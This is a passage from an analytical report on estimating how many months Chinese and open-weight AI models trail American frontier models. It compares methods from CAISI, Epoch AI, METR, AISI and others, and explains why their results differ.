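| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but it nearly disappears on easy tasks.

CAISI converts the score difference into months by finding when American models were at V4 Pro's level. It found V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI released 8.5 months before GPT-5.5. The American frontier therefore rose about 460 points in 8.5 months, or roughly 55 points a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points equals half a month of progress. Allowing for the errors in both models' scores, the gap is 460 ± 40 points, and 40 points is only about three weeks of progress.

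The choice of tests matters far more. Switching from the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report to CAISI's adds about six months to V4 Pro's lag. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this difference, because it only describes the uncertainty given CAISI's choice of tests.

The estimated lag can vary by subject even when the evaluator and method stay the same. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Claude Opus 4.6 on cybersecurity. Measured by release dates, GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was 6.1 months behind overall but 4.3 months behind on cybersecurity.

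### How the Epoch Capabilities Index differs

CAISI's formula has one number for each task, its difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works with whole benchmarks and gives each one both a difficulty D and a slope α. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model with ability C is

expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

The slope describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

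| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |

A lead of ten percentage points near the middle of the scale corresponds to about 5 ECI points on WeirdML but only 2 on ARC-AGI. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. At that rate, the lead equals 4.3 months on WeirdML and 1.6 months on ARC-AGI.

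Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for guessing and known errors in the tests. Scores outside that range carry little information about ability.

The data are also less uniform than those from CAISI's standardised tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs some of them and takes scores for the others from public leaderboards or developers' reports. If a model has several scores on a benchmark, for example at different effort settings, Epoch AI uses the highest.

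BrowseComp, Toolathlon and MCP-Atlas are not on the list, so Kimi K3's strong browsing result does not raise its ECI.

Because Epoch AI fits all the scores together, new data can change an old model's score, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro once led Claude Fable 5 by 0.29 points, but by 1 September 2026 it trailed by 0.77 points.

### Lags from the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures ability in human working time. It records how long people take to complete each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This is the model's time horizon. If the leader's horizon doubles at a steady rate,

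backward-looking lag = leader's doubling time × log₂(leader's horizon / follower's horizon).

The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies this method to METR's data. It estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, and that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. A ratio of 1.74 is 0.80 doublings (log₂ 1.74), so the lag is 0.80 × 5.5 = 4.4 months.

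Mozilla also estimates that the horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months. At that rate, they would reach the closed models' present level in 0.80 × 3.9 = 3.1 months, which is the forward-looking lag.

The Tom's Hardware headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US* presented Mozilla's figure as a gap between China and the United States, but the figure leaves out China's closed models. Mozilla calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction". It promotes open models, and its chief technology officer described the report as partly advocacy.

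METR also has little data on Chinese models. A commenter on *how far behind are open models* noted that the last Chinese model METR had tested was a Kimi K2 model from November 2025. Its horizon was 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Matching these two models gives a lag of more than eight months.

Mozilla's result agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of four months for open-weight models, but the two are not independent, because METR's time horizons are one of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, found that its ability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons.

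### One model, several lags: Kimi K3

In July 2026, scaling01 estimated K3's lag on two indexes, using all three methods. Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.53 (90% interval 153.87 to 158.21) from about ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's score, in its data of 1 September, is 157.33. The last row of the table uses Epoch AI's scores for K3 and the American models.

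| Backward-looking lag, in months | Neighbouring models | Interpolation | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis' index, July | 1.2–1.6 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Preliminary ECI, July | 4.4–5.3 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Epoch AI's ECI, September data | 4.4–5.3 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

**The choice of index** affects the estimated gap in months the most. On Artificial Analysis' index, K3 falls between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which were both less than two months old when K3 launched. On both versions of the ECI, K3 falls between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March.

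scaling01 attributes this to what the indexes contain. Agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index, and K3 is good at both. The ECI includes the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, on which K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. scaling01 regards Artificial Analysis' index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a better measure of general ability. A company choosing a coding assistant might reasonably care more about the shorter lag.

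**The method** changes the lag by about a month. In July, scaling01's trend method gave a longer lag than interpolation on both indexes because it compares the trend lines for the two countries, and K3 scored above the Chinese line. Interpolation uses K3's own score. scaling01 leaves open whether K3 is an outlier or the start of faster progress. The trend figure in the last row compares K3's own score with Epoch AI's frontier line, which partly explains why it is a month shorter.

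K3's later score was 1.8 points higher than its preliminary one. K3 still falls between the same two American models, so the range from neighbouring models did not change, but the interpolated lag fell by almost two weeks.

A small change can have a much larger effect if the analyst uses a cut-off. When Epoch AI compares the United States and China, it counts two models as equal if their scores are within one ECI point. It then measures how long ago the leading American model was last equal to or worse than the best Chinese one.

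GPT-5.4 Pro scores 1.22 points more than K3, slightly too many to count as its equal. The last American leader that K3 equals or beats is GPT-5.3 Codex. The lag is therefore 4.4 months, the time from 5 March, when GPT-5.4 Pro replaced GPT-5.3 Codex, to K3's release. If K3 had scored 0.22 points more, GPT-5.4 Pro would have counted as its equal. GPT-5.5 Pro replaced GPT-5.4 Pro on 23 April, so the lag would have been 2.8 months.

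K3's score is much less certain than that. Epoch AI's 90% interval runs from 154.74 to 159.70. The frontier trend passed the lower figure in early December 2025 and the higher one in mid-April 2026, so K3 could be 3.1 to 7.3 months behind.

This range is far wider than CAISI's half a month either way, probably because Epoch AI's calculation allows for a model doing unusually well or badly on a whole benchmark, while CAISI's treats each task as a separate piece of evidence. With hundreds of tasks, that makes CAISI's result look precise.

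**Looking forward**, scaling01 estimates that China will match Claude Mythos Preview (ECI 161) 11 months after the model's announcement on 7 April 2026. The estimate has a wide interval, and separate trends for two companies give shorter lags from the same date.

| Trend line | Reaches 161 | Lag in months | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | 7 March 2027 | 11.0 | 8.7–14.4 |
| Moonshot AI | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 | 7.1–10.6 |
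| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 | 6.6–12.5 |

These lags are longer than the backward-looking ones because they start from a much stronger model. Mythos Preview does not affect K3's lag by neighbouring models, because K3 scores far below it. The forward-looking lags also include the 3.3 months between Mythos Preview's announcement and K3's launch.

The two companies are projected to reach 161 before China as a whole because their trend lines are steeper. A country's best model can't be worse than the best model of one of its companies, but the projections can disagree because each line is extrapolated separately from different models. Picking the companies with the steepest lines also favours those whose latest scores were lucky.

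The intervals leave out some of the uncertainty because they treat Mythos Preview's score as exactly 161, although scaling01's 90% interval for it runs from 158 to 166. Moonshot would take seven months to gain the eight points spanned by that interval, at the 13.8 points a year that scaling01 estimates for it.

### Whether one scale can describe every ability

The ECI and CAISI's overall score both summarize a model's ability in a single number. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe ability, but there is evidence that it is a useful simplification. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model that does well in one area usually does well in others.

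But the exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tended to do the opposite. If one country's models share strengths and weaknesses in this way, their estimated lag will depend on which tests are used.

Epoch AI also calculates scores for single subjects. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains the method, which keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates the models' abilities from the tests in that subject. For cybersecurity, Epoch AI first had to add 34 benchmarks because the general index contained almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Its *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were 6–7 months behind on the resulting score in October 2026, a longer lag than on the general index.

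CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the American frontier on cybersecurity than overall. AISI put it four to seven months behind on cybersecurity, because it matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks.

### Missing and uninformative results

A missing score can bias the estimated lag in either direction. If nobody tested the first American model to reach a certain level, the analyst will date that level too late and underestimate the lag. If the missing model is Chinese, the analyst will overestimate the lag.

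Averages can also leave out the longest waits. *How far behind are open models* counts a score that no open-weight model has reached yet as pending and excludes it from the average, because the wait has no end date. In Epoch AI's September data, no Chinese model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro's score almost six months after its release. That wait was already longer than K3's 4.4-month lag behind the same model at launch.

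Even a complete set of scores may not help if the benchmark is nearly saturated. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified model of the ECI. In one example, a model's benchmark score determines its ECI to within 0.75 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. A score of 95% on the same benchmark would determine it only to within 4 points, or 3.4 months. The best BrowseComp scores are above 90%, so any lag calculated from that benchmark alone is similarly imprecise.

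### When the leader speeds up

The same gap in ability equals fewer months when the frontier is rising faster. In the September data, K3 is 5.15 ECI points behind Claude Fable 5, which is 4.4 months if the frontier rises by 14 points a year. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, and the same gap would have equaled more than ten months. So a fall in the lag between 2024 and 2026 does not show that Chinese models have come closer in ability.

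A sudden acceleration can also make the two kinds of lag differ. Suppose both countries improve by 6 points a year and the follower is 3 points behind, so both lags are six months. If the leader then speeds up to 14 points a year while the follower continues at 6, the gap after a year is 11 points. The backward-looking lag is then 9.4 months, but the follower would need 22 months to reach the leader's current level.

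Analysts disagree on exactly when the acceleration happened. Epoch AI's current trend starts with the first reasoning models in September 2024, while an earlier Epoch AI analysis put the change in April 2024. Moving the starting point changes the trend's slope, and therefore every lag calculated from it.

Dividing a score difference by an average rate of progress can also give a different lag from matching dates. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports for open-weight models corresponds to an average gap of 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, that gap would be almost seven months. Anyone quoting a lag from the ECI should therefore say how they calculated it.

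### Trend lines through a few models

Epoch AI's line for the frontier since September 2024 is fitted to 13 models, ten of them from OpenAI. It is the best available measure of American progress, but it mostly reflects OpenAI's. For 16 July 2026, the line predicts with 90% confidence that the next record-setting model will score between 160.2 and 168.6, a range equal to about seven months of progress.

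The slope is uncertain too. Ho and colleagues estimated the frontier's speed at 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A score gap that equals five months at the central estimate equals 6.1 months at 0.45 units a year and 4.1 months at 0.67.

Small errors in slope grow when analysts extend the lines to predict when one group will catch up. scaling01's lines for China and the United States cross in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis' index but never cross on the ECI. Mozilla's doubling times imply that open-weight models will catch up with closed ones around July 2027, if both rates continue.

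In June 2026 the software company Doubleword fitted a line to the lag of open-weight models on one benchmark and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) warned that a single benchmark might give an incomplete picture and repeated the analysis on 18 others. That December date has passed, and the best open-weight models are still some months behind.

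## Checking the answer against independent evaluations

Government institutes, research organisations and analysts have also measured the gap between the countries, using tests they ran or chose themselves. In most of their estimates since September 2025, Chinese or open-weight models are three to eight months behind the frontier. In others, the difference is about 3%.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute did not test web browsing in any of these evaluations. Their results show how close Chinese models are to American ones on other tasks, but they can't confirm a BrowseComp score.

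### CAISI's four evaluations

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost all of those 13. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks, according to NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

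That description fits some of the results better than others. On the cybersecurity test Cybench, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and V3.1 scored 40.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, they scored 89.8% and 89.0%. CAISI did not convert the results into months.

CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, only a modest improvement on V3.1. It beat GPT-5 on one of eight benchmarks, a mathematics test, by 1.3 points. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, beat it on all three agentic tests, which puts K2 Thinking more than five months behind on those tasks. CAISI's table has no error estimates, and its evaluation can't be used to check K2 Thinking's lead over GPT-5 on BrowseComp.

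**DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026.** CAISI found this model level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the frontier. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored almost the same overall (749 ± 46, against 800 ± 28 for V4 Pro).

**GLM-5.2, July 2026.** CAISI found this model level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed its coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) went further, reporting that GLM-5.2 could match the agentic capabilities of models like Opus 4.8. CAISI's results don't support either claim:

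| Benchmark | Agentic | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Yes | 41.7 | 60.7 | 19.0 |
| ExploitBench | Yes | 21.4 | 38.1 | 16.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 11.8 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Yes | 39.3 | 48.4 | 9.1 |
| FrontierScience | No | 74.5 | 79.5 | 5.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | No | 95.5 | 97.3 | 1.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | No | 91.4 | 90.9 | −0.5 |
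| OTIS-AIME 2025 | No | 98.6 | 97.1 | −1.5 |
| SMT 2025 | No | 97.8 | 95.7 | −2.1 |

GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.8 on the science and mathematics questions but scored lower on every agentic test. On PortBench, it also scored well below the older Opus 4.6. CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding.

### The cybersecurity tests of July 2026

AISI's first public analysis of the gap covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

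AISI also gave each model ten attempts at a 32-step task on a simulated company network. The task would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the frontier even when it came out.

AISI summarised these results as a lag of four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it had found in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. To make the two periods comparable, it used only 70 of its 96 short tasks. When it ran all 96 with up to 50 million tokens per task, the two models still matched the same American models.

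Later in July, the joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment tested Kimi K3 on the same network. These are the average results:

| Model | Average step reached, of 32 |
|---|---|
| Best American models | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |

K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and closed about a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American models, although the steps may not be equally difficult. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report two weeks earlier gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points between such tables means little.

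The institutes called the assessment preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests, and they based its overall cyber score only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. They did not estimate a lag in months.

### How Epoch AI gets seven months and four months

Epoch AI gets its seven-month figure for Chinese models by averaging the lag over every day since 2023 on which it can compare the two countries. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it falls. It ranged from four to 14 months and peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

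A daily average is therefore longer than a lag measured only on release days, such as Kimi K3's 4.4 months.

The seven-month average uses data only through December 2025, so it includes none of the Chinese models released in 2026. At that point, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the lag was about eight months.

Epoch AI found a shorter lag for open-weight models, averaging three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. Since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, one would expect the two kinds of estimate to be closer.

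Much of the difference may come from how Epoch AI decides that one model has caught up with another. For Chinese models, it requires a score within one point on its index. For open-weight models in 2026, it recalculated all the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule that requires the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher, the lag grows from four months to six.

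The open-weight and Chinese groups also differ, since some open-weight models are American, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama, and some Chinese models are closed. Subtracting four months from seven therefore doesn't isolate the effect of nationality, because the two figures are based on different rules, models and periods.

The rise from three months to four is weak evidence of a widening gap. The difference in index points grew from about 7 to 8, and the 90% interval for the later figure runs from 7 to 11. Epoch AI warns that both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed labs don't always release their best models.

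Epoch AI has since reported longer lags for two skills. In September 2026, it reported that open-weight models were about seven months behind at understanding photos of IKEA furniture assembly. The test used 60 photos covering three pieces of furniture. In October, it put GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model by its cybersecurity score, six to seven months behind.

### How a gap can be both 3% and seven months

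In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3%, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. According to Mint, the figure comes from LiveBench, a multi-subject benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, which is 2.3 points, or 2.8%, below the 83.4 scored by Anthropic's best model. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of around 3% the lowest on record. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the American lead at 2.7%.

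By late November the gap looked much larger on Artificial Analysis' index. Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. The gap is 28% when calculated the same way as Bloomberg's figure.

A percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the test is. Suppose a follower is seven months behind a leader that scores 160 on Epoch AI's index. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, the follower scores about 152. Epoch AI's formula then predicts these results on three invented benchmarks with a slope of 0.1:

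| Benchmark difficulty | Leader | Follower | Gap in points | Gap as % of leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 (easy) | 97.1% | 93.6% | 3.5 | 4% |
| 140 (medium) | 88.1% | 76.5% | 11.5 | 13% |
| 160 (hard) | 50.0% | 30.6% | 19.4 | 39% |

The follower is seven months behind in every row. CAISI's results show the same effect with real tests. GLM-5.2 scored 4% lower than GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 47% lower on PortBench.

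An analyst can also make the LiveBench gap look larger by comparing points lost instead of points scored. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 points, 14% more than the leader's 16.6.

On a rating scale, a percentage difference means even less, because the zero point is arbitrary. V4 Pro's rating of 800 in CAISI's evaluation is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI added 1,000 to every rating, the models' chances of solving each task would stay the same, but the gap would fall to 20%.

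The top six models on LiveBench, with V4.1 Flash in sixth, scored within 2.3 points of each other, so LiveBench may no longer separate the best models well. The 3% is still evidence that DeepSeek has a strong model, since weaker ones score lower, but it can't show how many months that model is behind. LiveBench also ranked only three Chinese models out of 15.

### Scores from different versions of an index

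Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' index in July 2026. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored 47 in November. The score was lower because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests, not because Moonshot's models had become worse.

| Model | July, v4.1 | August, v4.1.1 | September, v4.3 | Late November, v5.0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 63 | 51 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | – | 53 | 36 | – |
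| Qwen 3.8 27B | – | 52 | – | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | – | – | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | – | – | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | – | 65 |

The July scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026). The August scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), and the September scores come from Artificial Analysis' announcement of version 4.3. Tom's Hardware reported the November scores.

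Even a small update to an evaluation can change a model's score. Opus 5 gained two points in August, when Artificial Analysis replaced the models that grade some of the answers and updated one test. In September the company introduced harder tests and dropped GPQA-Diamond, on which leading models from both countries already scored above 90%. Opus 5 then fell by 12 points and V4 Pro 0813 by 17. The new tests widened the American model's lead from 10 points to 15, though neither model had changed.

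Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the tests in each version of the index. No test carried over unchanged from the July index to version 5.0.1. Five tests that were not in the July index make up 55% of the weight, and new versions of July's tests, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 in place of 2.1, make up the other 45%.

The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one grew from 4 points in late July to 18 in late November. Some of the increase comes from new American models and some from the new tests, but these scores can't show how much comes from each. Comparing Opus 5 and K3 on version 5.0.1 could separate the two.

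The tests Artificial Analysis added to the index in October cover programming, scientific work at a command line and expert-level questions. Tom's Hardware mentions the change of method and cites AA-Omniscience, which tests what models know and whether they make up answers, as an example of an added benchmark, but that test has been in the index since January 2026.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists scores for each version separately in an online gallery of models. If a model has no published score on version 5.0, Raschka (2026) marks that score as missing, even if the model has one on an earlier version.

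### Whether the gap is widening, steady or closing

The main independent estimates of the lag, in order of publication, are:

| Published | Evaluator | Models that trail | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight | General | 3 |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese | General | 7 (range 4–14) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 |
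| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight | General | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, V4 Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight | Furniture assembly | 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |

The models, subjects and rules change from row to row, so the last column cannot be read as a trend. Commentators have still used these results to support all three answers.

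The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* (May 2026) compared a CAISI chart, where the American and Chinese trend lines moved apart, with a chart of Artificial Analysis' index, where the gap stayed about the same. The Decoder suggested that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. In its text, CAISI does not mention a widening gap, only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months.

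In its next evaluation, CAISI estimated a shorter lag of about six months, but that doesn't prove that China was catching up. GLM-5.2 scored an average of only 1.5 points higher than V4 Pro on the eight benchmarks used for both models. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with an American model four months newer than the one it had matched with V4 Pro, possibly because it left abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest areas, out of the later score.

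Tom's Hardware wrote in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. This is a forecast based on tighter controls on chips and distillation, so it doesn't belong in a table of measured lags. The article also describes Epoch AI's October result as a gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, although that result covers only cybersecurity.

Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) correctly described AISI's result as being about open-weight models and cybersecurity. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* used the same result as evidence about Chinese AI in general. It quoted a technology executive who said, "What took 10 months now takes four", and expected the gap to disappear soon. Those figures are the longest lag in 2025 and the shortest in 2026. The middle of AISI's range fell much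 less, from 8 months to 5.5.

The fall from 15% to 3% in Bloomberg's figures is the most dramatic evidence of convergence, but it comes from one benchmark. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, shortly before the comparison, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, after it.

A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites "near-frontier performance" as one reason American companies adopt Chinese models. It also attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Neither statement gives the size or direction of the gap between the two countries' models.

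**The date of measurement** explains part of the disagreement over cybersecurity. AISI observed some of the largest jumps in its records in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 came out two months later and matched Opus 4.6, a model from before the jumps. AISI warned that this result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the newer ones. K3 was still far behind them in July, and in October Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months. Open-weight models may have gained ground until June and then lost some of it, but AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the difference between their estimates may not reflect a real change.

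**The subject** does not have a consistent effect. In cybersecurity, CAISI found a shorter lag than overall, while Epoch AI found a longer one.

**The choice of tests** matters more. It accounted for about six months of V4 Pro's lag. An evaluator who adds private tests halfway through a series may also find a widening gap even if neither country has sped up.

Evaluations run in China could provide another check. GPT-5.4 was still slightly ahead of the best Chinese model on LiveBrowseComp, which researchers in China ran. This suggests that the gap is not just a product of American testing, but the evidence comes from one benchmark on one date.

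The evidence for a lasting trend is weak. Most general estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones in 2026, and differences in method could account for much of that range. The evidence that a gap remains is stronger. Although some Chinese models led on individual benchmarks, none of these evaluators found one that matched the best American model overall.

### Whether the gap grows on longer agentic tasks

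Chinese models could do well on short questions and still fall behind when they have to plan and act for hours. CAISI's results seem to support this:

| Comparison | Average gap on agentic tests | Average gap on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking behind GPT-5 | 18.5 points (3 tests) | 2.9 points (5 tests) |
| GLM-5.2 behind Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.2 points (4 tests) | 0.5 points (5 tests) |
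| GLM-5.2 behind Claude Mythos Preview | 28.7 points (4 tests) | 2.1 points (5 tests) |

However, most of the other tests are nearly saturated, so they would show a small gap even if the true difference were large. A fairer comparison uses two tests on which neither model is close to the maximum. Opus 4.8's odds of success are 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on the agentic test SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 times on the non-agentic test FrontierScience. That still points to a larger gap on agentic work, but the FrontierScience difference is small enough to be due to chance.

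The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro point the other way. It trails GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract puzzles that need no tools, but by only 7 on SWE-bench Verified, which is agentic. On PortBench, also agentic, it trails by 34. PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are both difficult, and neither set of tasks is public. Either difficulty or private tasks could explain the large gaps better than the number of steps does.

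AISI's evaluation is the most direct test because it covers short and long tasks in one subject and measures the lag on both in months. GLM-5.2 lagged by four months on the short tasks and almost seven on the simulated network. V4 Pro lagged by five months on the short tasks and more than seven on the network. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or loses track of a long plan.

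Measurements of task length give lags similar to those from other tests. Mozilla estimates from METR's data that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study of 291 cybersecurity tasks, in which open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. In that study, the length of task that AI models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models can handle tasks about half as long as closed ones can.

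Such results depend on the token budget. In the Lyptus study, raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens increased the length of tasks GPT-5.3 Codex could handle from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, measured by how long the tasks take people. If closed models make better use of extra tokens than open ones, a larger budget will increase the lag.

BrowseComp most clearly shows that more steps don't always favour American models. An agent may search hundreds of times for one answer, yet the best Chinese and American models score within two points of each other. Kimi K3 also had a shorter lag on Artificial Analysis' July index than on Epoch AI's index, which gave less weight to agentic tasks. It did far worse in the simulated network, where it had to complete a chain of dependent steps in a subject where it was already weak.
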